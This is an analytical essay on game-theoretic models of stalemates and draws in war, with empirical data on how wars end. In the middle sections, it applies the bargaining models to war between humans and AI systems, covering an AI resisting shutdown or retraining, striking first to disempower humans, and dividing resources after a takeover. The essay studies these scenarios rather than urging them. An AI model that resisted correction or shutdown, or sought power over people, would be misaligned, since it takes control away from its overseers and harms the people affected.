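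These results depend on reading $p_1$ as a share of the resources. If $p_1$ were the probability of taking all the resources, the first round would end the contest even with $r = 0.5$.

### Waiting for the other side to quit

Two sides may keep up a stalemate because each hopes the other will give up. Economists call this a war of attrition, and the biologist John Maynard Smith introduced the model in 1974 to study animal conflicts. In *The War of Attrition in Continuous Time with Complete Information* (Hendricks, Weiss and Wilson, 1988), each side chooses when to concede. Each side gets less from conceding the longer it waits, but at any moment it does better if its rival concedes first.

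In the standard model's equilibrium where both sides might hold out, the stronger side is, oddly, more likely to quit first. Suppose the prize is worth 1 to each side, and the stronger side loses 0.05 a month by holding out while the weaker side loses 0.20. Each side must be indifferent between quitting and staying a little longer. The weaker side is indifferent only if the stronger side quits at a rate of 0.20 a month, because its expected gain from staying then equals its loss. By the same reasoning, the weaker side quits at a rate of 0.05 a month. The stalemate lasts four months on average, and the stronger side quits first four times out of five.

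Agastya and McAfee (2006), in *Continuing Wars of Attrition*, regard this as a defect of the model, because the stronger side can only stay or leave and can't use its lower costs to apply overwhelming force. They point to the American approach to war after Vietnam, which was to use a large force at the start, on the assumption that the public wouldn't tolerate a long conflict.

The war of attrition also doesn't describe a permanent standoff, because both sides keep taking losses until one of them leaves. A standoff can last indefinitely only if each side is content to hold its position and loses little or nothing by doing so.

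### When both sides stop trying

The Nature rule with $z = 1$, under which neither side makes any effort, is a simple case of this. Another round doesn't end the standoff, because the sides face the same choice again. It lasts until effort becomes less burdensome or the prize becomes more valuable.

Agastya and McAfee's model can produce a standoff even though any effort, however small, would beat an idle opponent. The model is a tug-of-war along a line with one side's home base at each end. In each battle, the side that makes more effort moves the front one step towards its rival's base, and if efforts are equal the front stays where it is. A side wins the war when the front reaches the other's base. Victory is worth $W$, an endless standoff is worth 0, and defeat is worth $-L$. Both sides care less about later events, so a side that is bound to lose would rather lose later.

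Both sides may stop fighting with the front somewhere in the middle. Either side could win the next battle with a small effort, but it would gain nothing, because the front would only move to another position where neither side fights. To make the effort worthwhile, it would have to win a long series of battles against an opponent that would resist harder as it neared defeat.

The solution becomes simple when the line consists of many short steps. Let $\lambda$ be the distance from the front to the defender's base, as a fraction of the whole line. Let $\gamma$ measure impatience, so that a prize a full line away is worth $e^{-\gamma}$ times its immediate value. From Agastya and McAfee's formulas, in an equilibrium with a standoff the attacker presses on to victory only if

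$$W - 2\gamma\lambda L > L$$

The left side is what the attacker gains from winning, minus the most it might have to spend to overcome the defender's resistance. The right side is what the defender would lose. Impatience strengthens the resistance because it makes postponing defeat more valuable. Fighting stops at any position where the condition fails for both sides. The model therefore predicts different ranges of resting positions for different payoffs:

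| W/L | Equivalent draw prize δ | Front can rest if γ = 1 | Front can rest if γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | Anywhere between the bases | Anywhere between the bases |
| 1.5 | 2/5 | Middle half of the line | Middle five sixths |
| 2 | 1/3 | Nowhere | Middle two thirds |
| 3 | 1/4 | Nowhere | Middle third |
| 4 | 1/5 | Nowhere | Nowhere |

The draw prize here restates the payoffs on the earlier scale, where immediate victory is worth 1 and immediate defeat is worth 0. If a side would lose at least as much from defeat as its opponent would gain from victory, the front can rest right up to that side's base. As victory becomes more valuable relative to a standoff, the range of positions where the front can rest shrinks and then disappears.

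Inside that range, a front that moves has no tendency to return to its old position. If a local commander attacks without orders and gains a mile, the standoff can continue at the new line just as well as at the old one. At the edge of the range, the side closer to defeat has more to gain from the next battle than its opponent and is more likely to win it. Agastya and McAfee describe this as a last-ditch attempt to force a draw. If the front gets past that point, the attacker becomes more likely to win each battle, and its chances improve as it approaches the enemy's base.

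This protection fails when one side's cost advantage is large enough. Take $\gamma = 3$ and $W = 2L$. When both sides have the same costs, the front can rest anywhere in the middle two thirds of the line. If one side's cost of effort falls by half, the front can rest only in that side's half, and that side wins if the front starts anywhere in its opponent's half. If the cost falls to a quarter of its original level, the front has no resting position, and that side wins wherever the front starts. A large enough advantage also breaks the standoff in single rounds under the three rules, but here any cost advantage above 3.5 to 1 is already enough.

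A weaker side can offset its disadvantage if it would lose much more from defeat. Agastya and McAfee apply the model to colonial wars, in which the stronger power can go home after losing but the defenders face extinction. As the defenders' loss from defeat grows without limit, the region in which the colonial power would win disappears. Lower costs still favour the colonial power, so the result depends on how large its cost advantage is compared with the defenders' potential loss.

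### Quiet that leads to defeat

A lack of fighting doesn't prove there is a standoff. Konrad and Kovenock (2005), in *Equilibrium and Efficiency in the Tug-of-War*, study almost the same contest but change two assumptions. Defeat is worth 0, the same as never finishing, and when efforts are equal, the front moves in favour of the side with the advantage. That is the side whose prize is larger after discounting for the number of steps it still needs to win.

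In the equilibrium, serious fighting happens only at one position or at two neighbouring ones, called tipping states. Everywhere else neither side makes any effort, but the front keeps moving until one side wins. The losing side doesn't resist, because winning a battle would only bring it closer to a tipping state, where it would expect to spend as much as it could gain.

Suppose ten steps separate one side's victory from the other's, each step reduces the value of a future prize by 10%, and one side values victory four times as much as the other. (Fighting at a quarter of the cost has the same effect.) The side with the advantage wins without a fight from every position except one step from defeat. Even there, it wins the only battle 71% of the time and then meets no resistance. If each step instead reduces the value of a prize by 30%, distance matters more, and the weaker side wins without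 a fight if it is within two steps of victory.

In the 2006 version of the paper, Konrad and Kovenock explain that if defeat is worse than delay, the losing side benefits from postponing it, even with no hope of recovery, and the contest may go on forever with hardly any fighting. The losing side gains nothing by holding on when defeat is no worse than delay. Agastya and McAfee's formula has the same implication, since the resting positions disappear as $L$ approaches zero while $W$ stays the same.

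The rule for what happens when efforts are equal is just as important. A front that stays where it is when both sides do nothing can remain there indefinitely. If it drifts towards the weaker side's base, that side has to fight just to hold its position. Trench lines probably resemble the first case, while a besieged city running out of food resembles the second, because the defenders lose if neither side acts.

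### What can upset the balance

McAfee (2000), in an earlier version of the tug-of-war paper, found that peaceful coexistence is more likely when victory brings a smaller reward or defeat a greater loss, because the number of positions where the front can rest increases. Making effort easier for both sides by the same amount should reduce that number, so a new weapon can destabilise a standoff even if both sides have it. If effort becomes easier for only one side, the resting positions shift towards that side's base, and there may be more or fewer of them.

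McAfee uses Switzerland as an example of a lasting standoff. Its mountains and well-armed population made it hard for its stronger neighbours to invade, and Switzerland had little to gain from conquering them. McAfee also mentions the long pauses in the Hundred Years War and peaceful coexistence in the Cold War. These examples are consistent with the model, but they don't test it, since McAfee chose them with the outcomes already known. The model also predicts that both sides fight hardest when one is near defeat, which McAfee concedes seems implausible for many military conflicts.

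For some payoffs the model has two equilibria, one in which both sides rest and one in which they fight to the end. In the second, both sides expect to lose more than they gain around the middle of the line. Each would like to stop, but not if stopping means losing the war. Both equilibria exist when $W = 1.5L$ and $\gamma = 1$, but with $\gamma = 3$ instead, resting is the only one. McAfee calls deterrence strong if resting is the only equilibrium and weak if fighting to the end is also an equilibrium. Under weak deterrence, a standoff can break down if each side comes to expect that the other will fight, even if strength, costs and the value of the prize stay the same.

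## Does the chance of a draw make an attack more or less attractive?

A standoff lasts only as long as neither side prefers to attack. Political scientists usually study the choice to attack with the bargaining model of war, in which two sides either fight over something or agree to divide it. The model normally leaves out draws. If a draw restores the status quo, the chance of one makes an attack less attractive to a side that holds little, but can make it more attractive to a side that already holds a lot.

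### Why some deal normally beats war

War destroys things, so both sides would do better to settle beforehand on the outcome they expect from fighting and share what the war would have destroyed. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) illustrates this with two people who can split $100 if they agree how. If they don't agree, each can pay $20 to fight, with a 50% chance of winning the whole $100. Fighting is then worth $30 to each on average, so both do better with any split that gives each of them more than $30.

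Let $w_1$ and $w_2$ be the two sides' costs of war, measured in units of the prize. Without draws, side 1 expects $p_1 - w_1$ from fighting and side 2 expects $1 - p_1 - w_2$. Both prefer a deal to fighting if it gives side 1 a share between $p_1 - w_1$ and $p_1 + w_2$.

Fearon's result assumes that both sides know there is one true probability of victory, even if they estimate it differently, that neither likes gambling over the prize, and that they can divide it as finely as they want. He doubts that indivisible prizes explain many wars, since states can add payments or bring in other issues. Rivals can also share an indivisible prize by lottery, as Mafia families have done with construction contracts.

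He finds two better explanations for why rational states still fight. They may hide or exaggerate their strength to get a better deal, or they may be unable to trust each other to keep one.

When no deal is available, each side compares war with what it already has. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, calls a state dissatisfied if it prefers fighting to the status quo. In his model, war eliminates one state or the other and destroys a fraction $d$ of the territory, so a state with a status quo share of $q$ is dissatisfied if $p_1(1-d) > q$. Baliga and Sjöström's (2024) survey of such models, *Causes of War*, states the assumption explicitly: "War is always decisive".

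### A draw that restores the status quo

If a draw instead restores the status quo, side 1's expected share after the war is $p_1 + p_d q$, as before. Side 1 attacks if this exceeds the $q$ it holds now by more than its cost of war, which simplifies to

$$p_1(1-q) - p_2\,q > w_1$$

A win adds the $1-q$ that side 1 doesn't have, and a defeat costs it the $q$ that it does have. A draw changes nothing, so draws matter only because they make victory and defeat less likely. For a strength ratio of 4, with the three rules set as before, the stronger side's expected gain before costs is:

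| Stronger side already holds | No draws | Nature rule (z = 1) | Margin rule (c = 3) | Sweep rule (k = 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.60 | 0.43 | 0.44 | 0.50 |
| 50% | 0.30 | 0.21 | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| 80% | 0 | 0 | 0.053 | 0.096 |

A side that holds 20% would gain 0.8 from victory and lose only 0.2 from defeat, so draws make an attack less attractive to it. For a side that holds 80%, these stakes are reversed. The sweep rule turns 16 percentage points of victories and 16 points of defeats into draws, which raises this side's expected gain from attacking by $0.16 \times 0.8 - 0.16 \times 0.2 = 0.096$. Under that rule, draws make an attack more attractive to any side that holds more than half, whatever the strength ratio. Under the margin rule with $R = 4$, they do so only if the side holds more than 65%.

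The Nature rule never has this effect on an attack that was unprofitable before. To see why, let $v = p_1/(p_1+p_2)$ be side 1's chance of winning a war that somebody wins. The expected gain can then be written as

$$p_1(1-q) - p_2\,q = (1-p_d)(v - q)$$

Draws reduce the first factor under every rule. Under the Nature rule, $v$ stays at 0.80, so draws shrink the gain or the loss but can't turn one into the other. The margin and sweep rules turn a larger share of the weaker side's wins into draws, which raises $v$ to 0.88 and 0.94 respectively.

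Costs matter too, because the attacker pays them even if the war changes nothing. The table gives the largest share that the stronger side could hold and still break even by attacking, again with $R = 4$:

| Cost of war to the stronger side | No draws | Nature rule | Margin rule | Sweep rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.88 | 0.94 |
| 0.05 | 0.75 | 0.73 | 0.80 | 0.87 |
| 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.52 | 0.57 | 0.65 |
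| 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.24 | 0.26 | 0.35 |

When the losses from war are small, the chance of a draw under the margin and sweep rules makes a side that already holds most of the prize more willing to fight for the rest. When those losses are 0.4, the chance of a draw makes the stronger side more cautious under all three rules.

Both sides still prefer some deals to war, because a draw of this kind adds no losses beyond those of fighting. But the range of those deals moves. Suppose the stronger side holds 80% of the total, and each side would lose the equivalent of 5% of the total by fighting. When draws are impossible, both sides prefer peace if the stronger side gets between 75% and 85%, so the status quo is safe. Under the sweep rule the range is 85% to 95%, so the weaker side has to give up about five percentage points to keep the peace.

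Draws can also protect a side that holds more than its strength would justify. Suppose Fearon's two people start with $80 and $20. Without draws, the poorer one expects $30 from fighting, after subtracting the $20 cost, and attacks. If half of their fights end in a draw that leaves each with what they had, the poorer one has a 25% chance of $100 and a 50% chance of keeping $20. That averages $35, or $15 after the cost of fighting, which is less than the $20 the poorer one already has, so they stay at peace.

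### A draw that ruins both sides

A harmless draw insures the attacker against defeat. If the draw itself does damage, it has the opposite effect. With a draw prize of δ, the attacker's expected gain before other costs is $p_1 + \delta p_d - q$. With $R = 4$ and the sweep rule:

| What a draw does | Gain if the stronger side holds 20% | Gain if it holds 80% |
|---|---|---|
| Restores the status quo | 0.50 | 0.10 |
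| Leaves both with nothing (δ = 0) | 0.44 | −0.16 |
| Costs each side as much as the prize is worth (δ = −1) | 0.12 | −0.48 |

The difference is largest when no amount of strength can rule out a draw. Suppose the chance of a draw can't fall below 0.3, and an attacker with unlimited strength already holds a share $q$ of the prize. If a draw restores the status quo, the attacker gains $0.7(1-q)$ before costs. This is positive unless it already holds everything, so the risk of a draw doesn't remove the incentive to attack. If a draw instead costs each side as much as the prize is worth, the gain is $0.4 - q$, so an attacker that already holds more than 40% does better not to attack, however strong it is.

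Powell gives another reason for war, which is that keeping up its defences forever may cost a state more than trying to remove the threat. The chance of a draw weakens this reason, because a drawn war leaves the threat in place. Suppose future defence costs are worth 0.1 of the prize. If wars always produce a winner, attacking saves that 0.1, but if half of wars are drawn, the expected saving is only 0.05. The same would apply to humans who attacked an AI system to avoid the continuing cost of containing it.

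### Attacking out of fear

Some attackers would prefer peace but expect the other side to strike first. Baliga and Sjöström show how this fear can spread. In their model, two sides each hold half of the prize, and a side that attacks alone is more likely to win. Each side also has a cost of attacking that the other can't observe. Sides with low costs attack whatever the other does. Sides with slightly higher costs attack because they fear the other side is one of these, and the same fear then leads sides with still higher costs to attack.

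Suppose striking first raises the chance of winning from 50% to 70%, war costs each side 0.1, and each side also has a private cost of attacking, spread evenly between 0.08 and 0.19. Only 18% of possible opponents would attack a side they knew would not attack, yet in the only equilibrium everyone attacks.

Now suppose half of wars end in a draw that restores the status quo, whoever strikes first. Striking first then adds only 0.1 to a side's expected holding, and the losses from fighting cancel that gain. Nobody would attack an opponent they knew to be peaceful, so the chain of fear never starts, and everyone stays at peace in the only equilibrium. This result depends on draws being common even after a surprise attack, because if surprise made them rare, striking first would keep most of its value.

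### Why humans and AI systems might fail to agree

Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* (2025) applies the bargaining model to conflict between humans and AI systems whose goals differ from theirs. The winner takes all the resources except those that the war destroys. If an AI system has a 30% chance of winning and war destroys a fifth of the resources, the AI system can expect 0.24 of the original total from war and humans can expect 0.56. A deal would let them divide the remaining 0.20. Goldstein leaves out AI systems that are vastly more powerful than humans. He compares that case to people stepping on anthills, where the stronger side loses almost nothing in the conflict and the model is of little use.

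Within that limit, he argues that the usual obstacles to peace would be especially serious. The first is disagreement about who would win. Humans have trouble measuring what AI systems can do, there are no past wars like this to learn from, and AI systems may be immune to biological weapons but vulnerable in unfamiliar ways. Humans may also be overconfident if they think of AI systems as tools that could never fight back.

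Draws make this kind of disagreement less dangerous. In Fearon's example, two people can agree to split $100 or each pay $20 to fight for all of it. If both are certain they would win, each demands at least $80 and no deal is possible. If they agree that 70% of fights would end in a draw that gives each of them $50, but each is still certain of winning the rest, each expects only $45 from fighting, and an even split satisfies both.

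But draws also give the two sides another thing to disagree about. Suppose both agree that an AI system would win four out of five decisive wars, and that humans currently hold 80% of the resources. If the AI system believes a draw is impossible, it expects an average of 80% of the resources from war, before counting losses from the fighting. If humans believe half of wars would end in a draw that restores the status quo, they expect 50%. These shares add up to 130%, so no division satisfies both sides unless their combined losses from war would exceed 30% of the resources. Better tests of AI capabilities, which Goldstein recommends, wouldn't settle this dispute unless they also helped to predict stalemates.

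### Growth and preventive war

Goldstein's second cause of war is a shift in power. If AI systems keep improving, humans can't rely on today's agreement, because a stronger AI system could demand better terms later. Humans may therefore attack while they still have a good chance of winning, and an AI system that expects this may attack first. Some disputes would be about power itself, and neither side can easily compromise on these. For example, an AI system that agrees to an off switch becomes weaker in every later dispute.

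Whether draws reduce the temptation to attack early depends on what happens to the growth in strength. Suppose an AI system and humans are equally strong today and each hold half of the resources, but next year the AI system will be four times as strong. Suppose also that by threatening war it will then be able to get what it would expect to get by fighting one. This example ignores the costs of fighting.

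| | Humans' expected share if they wait | If they attack today | Gain from attacking |
|---|---|---|---|
| No draws | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| Sweep rule (k = 2), growth continues after a draw | 0.20 | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| Sweep rule (k = 2), a draw ends the growth | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.30 |

If the AI system keeps growing after a draw, the attack has only postponed the problem, and the chance of a draw halves humans' incentive to attack. But if the fighting destroys enough data centres to stop the growth for good, a draw gives humans most of what they wanted, and they have as much incentive to attack as if draws were impossible.

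### Keeping a war limited

The third cause in Goldstein's paper is about how far a war escalates once it has started. He draws on the economist Thomas Schelling, who argued that enemies often limit a war by stopping at an obvious line, such as a coast, a border, or the difference between nuclear and conventional weapons. Neither side has to propose the line, because both can see it and expect the other to see it too.

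Goldstein represents the choice with this game, in which the first number in each cell is the row player's payoff:

| | Other side fights a total war | Other side fights a limited war |
|---|---|---|
| **Total war** | 0.1, 0.1 | 0.3, 0 |
| **Limited war** | 0, 0.3 | 0.4, 0.4 |

Each side wants to do what the other does. With these payoffs, a side should hold back only if it thinks there is at least a 50% chance that the other will too. Goldstein argues that AI systems and humans would struggle to reach that level of trust because they lack shared stopping points. An AI system may have no civilians that humans could spare in return for the safety of their own, and no cities or territory. Its data centres may be inside human cities.

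This is a reason to expect escalation, but escalation may not produce a winner. Suppose half of all total wars end in a draw that returns both sides to the payoff of 0.4. If a draw is just as likely when only one side escalates, all the payoffs move halfway towards 0.4 and the required level of trust stays at 50%. If draws happen only when both sides escalate, mutual total war is worth 0.25 instead of 0.1, and each side needs to be 71% confident that the other will hold back before it does so itself. This second case is closer to contest rules under which matched efforts produce more draws.

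The prospect of a ruinous draw makes restraint easier. If half of mutual total wars end in a draw that gives each side a payoff of −0.1, total war has an average payoff of zero when both sides choose it, and a side should hold back if it sees any chance that the other will hold back too. Conversely, the hope of a tolerable stalemate can make it harder to keep a war limited.

Goldstein suggests deliberately creating stopping points. Humans could give AI systems their own territory, possibly in Antarctica, or match each human city to a computing cluster so that both sides have something comparable to lose. He doesn't estimate how well either would work. Publishing a list of matching targets could create the symmetry that is missing, but each side would also learn from it where an attack would hurt most.

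### Attack or ignore

Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, consider the earlier decision of whether to start a conflict. Under current law, a company may shut down or retrain an AI system that doesn't do what the company wants, so an AI system with its own goals would have reason to resist. Governments would probably support the company. In their game, each side can either ignore the other and pursue its own goals, or attack, which means trying to disempower the other permanently.

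If the two sides ignore each other, each gets 3,000. If only one attacks, it gets 5,000 and the other gets nothing. If both attack, each gets 1,000. Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, so both attack and end up worse off than if neither had, which makes this a prisoner's dilemma. Salib and Goldstein concede that other payoffs would produce a different game, but the first two columns below show that frequent draws don't have to change the game. Each column gives one side's payoffs, and in the last two, half of all attacks end in a draw.

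| | No draws | Draws restore peace | Draws leave both with nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both ignore | 3,000 | 3,000 | 3,000 |
| This side attacks, the other ignores | 5,000 | 4,000 | 2,500 |
| This side ignores, the other attacks | 0 | 1,500 | 0 |
| Both attack | 1,000 | 2,000 | 500 |
| Best choice | Attack | Attack | Do what the other does |

A harmless draw leaves an attacker as well off as peace would, so attacking remains the best choice however likely draws are, unless attacking itself lowers the attacker's payoff. If each attack lowers it by 500, a side prefers to leave a peaceful opponent alone only when the chance of a draw exceeds 75%. If draws instead leave both sides with nothing, a 40% chance is enough. The game then has a peaceful equilibrium, but also one in which both sides attack.

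To make peace more valuable, Salib and Goldstein propose giving AI systems the right to make contracts, own property and sue for damages, so that humans and AI systems can trade. Each trade benefits both sides, and an attack would end all future trade. They argue that a right not to be shut down wouldn't be enough by itself, because humans would gain by withdrawing it later and AI systems would know this. In the attack-or-ignore game, ignoring a peaceful opponent is the better choice only if trade raises the value of peace above 5,000. Even then, a side that expects to be attacked does better by attacking.

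### More actors and more choices

Treating humans as one player hides a conflict of interest among them. Salib and Goldstein note that the company gets the benefits of shutting down an AI system, while everyone shares the risk of retaliation. The attack condition can therefore hold for the company even when it fails for humans as a whole. Suppose an AI system holds 20% of the resources and is as strong as the humans who would fight it, and the sweep rule applies with $k = 2$. Humans as a whole expect to lose 0.15 by attacking. A company that owns 5% of the resources and would keep everything taken from the AI system expects to gain 0.04, because most of what humans stand to lose belongs to other people.

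Adding defence as a third choice can also change the game. In this version, each attack still costs an extra 500, but a side can spend 300 on a defence that turns 80% of attacks on it into harmless draws. Mutual attack is no longer an equilibrium, because a side under attack does better to defend itself. Permanent peace is not an equilibrium either, because a side that expected no attack would stop defending itself. In the symmetric equilibrium, each side defends itself 86% of the time, attacks 12.5% of the time, and otherwise does neither. The chance of at least one attack is still 23%, but each side's expected payoff is about 2,600, compared with 500 when both attack.

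In the two-choice game, a harmless draw did nothing to discourage attacks. These numbers are only illustrations, but they show that it can make attacks much rarer if a side can spend resources to make draws more likely.

### A deal could still be bad for humans

Even if humans and a much stronger AI system reached a deal, it might leave humans with very little. An AI system has no reason to accept less than it would expect from war, so the most that humans can get is

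$$p_2 + p_d(1-q) + w_1$$

where side 1 is the AI system. Suppose it is 100 times as strong as humans, holds 20% of the resources before the conflict, and would lose 1% of the total by fighting.

| | Most that humans could keep in a deal |
|---|---|
| No draws | 2% |
| Sweep rule (k = 2) | 3% |
| Sweep rule with a draw floor of 0.3 | 26% |

Farming alone takes up more than two fifths of the world's habitable land, so a deal that left humans with 2% or 3% of the world's resources could be a disaster for most people. An ordinary chance of a draw hardly helps humans, because it almost disappears when one side is 100 times as strong. If a draw floor existed, it would help them a great deal.

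Those figures are also upper limits. If the AI system could make a final offer, it would offer humans only what they expected from war, minus their own costs of fighting.

The threat of mutual ruin rules out very few divisions of the prize. With the same floor of 0.3, but with each side losing as much in a draw as the prize is worth, the AI system would accept a deal that left humans with as much as 64%. But humans would rather surrender everything than fight, so the outcome depends on which side is more willing to risk ruin.

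Salib and Goldstein expect humans to remain useful to AI systems for longer than many people think. Even an AI system that is better than humans at everything may do best to specialise and pay humans to do the rest. If so, it would lose that trade by destroying them, and that loss adds to $w_1$ and improves the terms humans can get. Their argument is mainly about AI systems of roughly human-level power, and they accept that far stronger ones may need nothing from humans and risk nothing by attacking them.

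## How often do wars end without a winner, and does superior strength prevent it?

Before 1946, wars between states nearly always had a winner. Since then, between a third and a half of the pairs of states that went to war have fought to a draw, and most civil wars since the Cold War have ended without a winner. The usual measure of military strength is a poor guide to the outcome, partly because the measure is crude and partly because a side that expects to lose badly often gives in without a war.

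### Draws before and after 1946

In *Where Have All the Victories Gone?* (2009), the political scientist Virginia Page Fortna compared three datasets on wars between states. She counted each pair of opposing states separately, so a war between one state and an alliance of three counts as three. For civil wars, she compared the Cold War with the years after it.

| Wars | Data | No winner, earlier period | No winner, later period |
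|---|---|---|---|
| Between states, before and after 1946 | Militarized Interstate Disputes | under 6% | almost half |
| Between states, before and after 1946 | Stam | under 8% | 35% |
| Between states, before and after 1946 | Correlates of War | 0.5% | 44% |
| Civil wars, during and after the Cold War | | 13 of 61 (21%) | 38 of 54 (70%) |

The change in civil wars is too large to be explained by chance. If the wars are independent of one another, the gap of 49 percentage points is about six times its standard error.

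The figures for wars between states are harder to interpret because one large war can contribute many pairs of opposing states. Suppose there are nine wars between two states each, three of them drawn, and one world war in which six states defeat five others. Three of the ten wars, or 30%, are draws. But the world war contributes 30 of the 39 pairs, so only 3 pairs, or 8%, drew. The years before 1946 include both world wars. In the Correlates of War data, 0.5% amounts to one draw in 200 pairs, although the project lists fewer than a hundred wars between states since 1816.

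Counting pairs of opposing states can also inflate the later figures. More than a dozen states fought North Korea and China in the Korean War, which ended close to the line where it began, so that one war can add many draws to the count. A count of whole wars would probably show a smaller rise in draws.

### What counts as a draw

The three collections define a draw differently. The Militarized Interstate Disputes data, which include threats and clashes short of war, count a dispute as a stalemate if it favours neither side and leaves the status quo largely in place. They put compromises in a separate category. The Correlates of War project identifies the winning and losing sides and treats a war as tied if neither label fits. Allan Stam, who compiled his data for a 1996 book on why states win or lose wars, thinks of a draw as a decision by both sides to stop before either has beaten the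 other.

Korea again shows why coders might disagree about a war's outcome. A coder who compares the front in 1953 with the border in 1950 would call the war a draw. One who compares the result with the two sides' aims has to choose a date, because the aims of the United Nations forces changed. They set out to defend South Korea, which they did, then tried and failed to unify the country, and later settled for defending the South again.

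The codings therefore agree only moderately, with correlations between 0.45 and 0.72. If two coders each labeled half of all pairs as draws, they would disagree on about 28% of pairs at a correlation of 0.45 and about 14% at 0.72, compared with about 50% if they labeled pairs by coin toss.

This is a good reason to doubt how any particular war is labeled, but it casts less doubt on the trend. Draws become much more common in all three collections, even though their compilers often disagree about individual wars.

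### Unable to win and able to stop

According to Fortna, a war ends in a draw only if neither side can win outright and both can agree to stop. A deadlocked war may continue for years if the sides can't agree, for example because each fears that the other will use a ceasefire to rearm.

The two conditions correspond to the draw probability, $p_d$, and to $h$, the chance that the sides fight again after a draw. Suppose two evenly matched sides draw half of their rounds. If they fight again after 95% of draws, about 5% of their wars end in a lasting standoff. If they never fight again after a draw, the share rises to 50%. This increase is close to the one in Fortna's data, and it occurs without any change in how often rounds are drawn.

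A change in the fighting could produce the same rise. If the sides resumed fighting after half of their draws throughout, an increase in $p_d$ from 10% to two thirds would also raise the share of standoffs from 5% to 50%. We can't distinguish between these explanations using only a record of how wars ended.

Fortna's preferred explanation, peacekeeping, works mainly through the second condition. Neutral observers or troops between two armies make a surprise attack harder, so each side can accept a ceasefire with less fear of being cheated. The dates also fit, since the United Nations began to monitor ceasefires between states in the late 1940s but rarely sent peacekeepers into civil wars until the Cold War was ending.

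She also tested rival explanations, including a change in the relative capabilities of warring states. If states had started to fight only well-matched opponents, draws would have become more common even without peacekeepers.

The peacekeeping explanation may reverse cause and effect, since draws may lead to peacekeeping. According to a summary of Fortna's earlier study of civil wars, *Does Peacekeeping Keep Peace?* (2004), peacekeepers who come with the parties' consent are more likely to go where the government and the rebels have reached a stalemate. If so, draws and peacekeepers would appear together even if the peacekeepers had no effect on how wars end. Peacekeeping can cause a draw only if the two sides are counting on it while they are still deciding whether to stop fighting.

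In *How Civil Wars End*, Howard and Stark offer a rival explanation for the change in civil wars, based on the international system. They argue that during the Cold War the superpowers saw any gain for one as a loss for the other, and fighting to the finish became the most acceptable way to end a civil war. If they are right, the end of that rivalry changed what outside powers wanted from civil wars at the same time as peacekeeping expanded, so we can't tell from timing alone which mattered more. But their account doesn't explain the earlier change in wars between states, where draws became common near the start of the Cold War.

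Later research on whether peacekeeping works only partly supports Fortna's argument. Caplan (2017), in *Why Peace endures*, combined case studies of six countries with a statistical analysis of 205 periods of peace since 1990. Caplan found little evidence that United Nations peacekeeping made peace last longer in general, but it did seem to help where it supported a negotiated settlement. Those cases matter most for Fortna's explanation, because the two sides have agreed to stop. The general result may also understate the effect of peacekeeping, because peacekeepers tend to go to the more difficult conflicts.

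Caplan found that peace is more stable after a victory, and so did Fortna's 2004 study. Negotiated settlements break down more often, so some of the wars counted as draws in the data had only paused.

### Conflicts that fade out

More recent data come from the Uppsala Conflict Data Program (UCDP), a Swedish research project that records armed conflicts in which at least one side is a government. From these data, the Institute for Economics & Peace's *Global Peace Index 2026* (2026) calculates how the endings have changed:

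| How the conflict ended | 1970s | 2010s |
|---|---|---|
| Clear victory for one side | 49% | about 9% |
| Peace agreement | 23% | about 4% |
| Some other way | 28% | about 87% |

The last row is what remains after subtracting the first two. *Behind the evolution to a less peaceful world*, on the institute's Vision of Humanity website, makes the same comparison but changes "roughly nine" per cent to "fewer than nine" and concludes that nobody wins or loses wars any more.

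That conclusion goes too far, because the remaining 87% are not all draws. They include ceasefires and cases in which one of the parties ceased to exist, but the most common ending is what UCDP calls low activity. The *UCDP Conflict Termination Dataset Codebook* (Kreutz, 2021) defines a conflict as active in any calendar year with at least 25 battle deaths, and the episode is over if the next year has fewer. Low activity means that deaths fell below this threshold without a victory or an agreement that would put the ending in another category.

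A conflict can fade out in this way because one side has nearly won. Kreutz warns that successful military operations may account for some of these endings, while in others the rebels turned to non-violent methods, reorganised, explored negotiations or fought among themselves. In the Algerian civil war, the data record a low-activity ending for the rebel group GIA in 2003, although it still made occasional attacks in 2004 and 2005. By 2010 its remaining members had joined another armed group. UCDP codes only the last active year and the first inactive one, so later events don't affect the label.

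The threshold also makes conflicts that fade and return count more than once. If a conflict returns to 25 deaths after a quiet year, UCDP starts a new episode, which later gets its own recorded ending. If the government wins five of ten conflicts for good and the other five each fade out three times, half of the conflicts end in victory, but victories make up only 5 of the 20 recorded endings, or 25%. This could explain part of the fall in the share of victories if conflicts now flare up and subside more often than they did in the 1970s.

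Conflicts that fade sometimes resume. Thomas Morgan, the institute's chief research officer, cites Boko Haram in Nigeria, whose conflict faded after 2009 and resumed in 2011 and 2012. In an interview for Security Management's *Global Peacefulness is Deteriorating* (2026), he says the grievances behind such conflicts remain when deaths drop below the threshold. In 2025 there were 65 active conflicts involving a state, the most since 1946, according to Transcend's *Conflict Trends*.

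Another coding rule has the opposite effect. If a government defeats one rebel group and its other conflicts with rebels over the same issue fade out in the same year, the whole conflict counts as a victory. So even the 9% may include some incomplete victories.

These data are not directly comparable with Fortna's. In the 1970s, about half of the UCDP conflicts ended without a victory, whereas in her count only a fifth of civil wars did so during the Cold War. A rebellion that kills 30 people and then subsides can enter the UCDP data, but the Correlates of War project normally requires at least 1,000 battle deaths for a war.

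Fading conflicts also fit Fortna's definition badly, because neither side has won but in most cases they haven't agreed to stop either. Peacekeepers who come to support an agreement can't have caused an ending without one, so her explanation is of little use for most endings in the 2010s.

### Why deadlocks last

The Institute for Economics & Peace attributes the decline in victories and settlements largely to foreign sponsors. Regional powers give their clients enough help to avoid defeat, but they don't act together to impose terms. Many armed groups can also fund themselves through drugs, gold or protection money.

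Both causes are at work in Sudan, where a civil war between the army and the Rapid Support Forces (RSF) began in April 2023. The army recaptured Khartoum in March 2025, and the RSF took El Fasher, the capital of North Darfur, that October. By April 2026 the army held the north, centre and east, the RSF dominated the west, and no settlement was expected. The army's backers include Egypt, and the RSF's main backer is the United Arab Emirates. United Nations experts estimated that the RSF also produced about $860 million worth of gold in 2024. Neither side runs short of the means to fight, so neither has to negotiate. Fortna's first condition seems to hold in Sudan, but the second does not.

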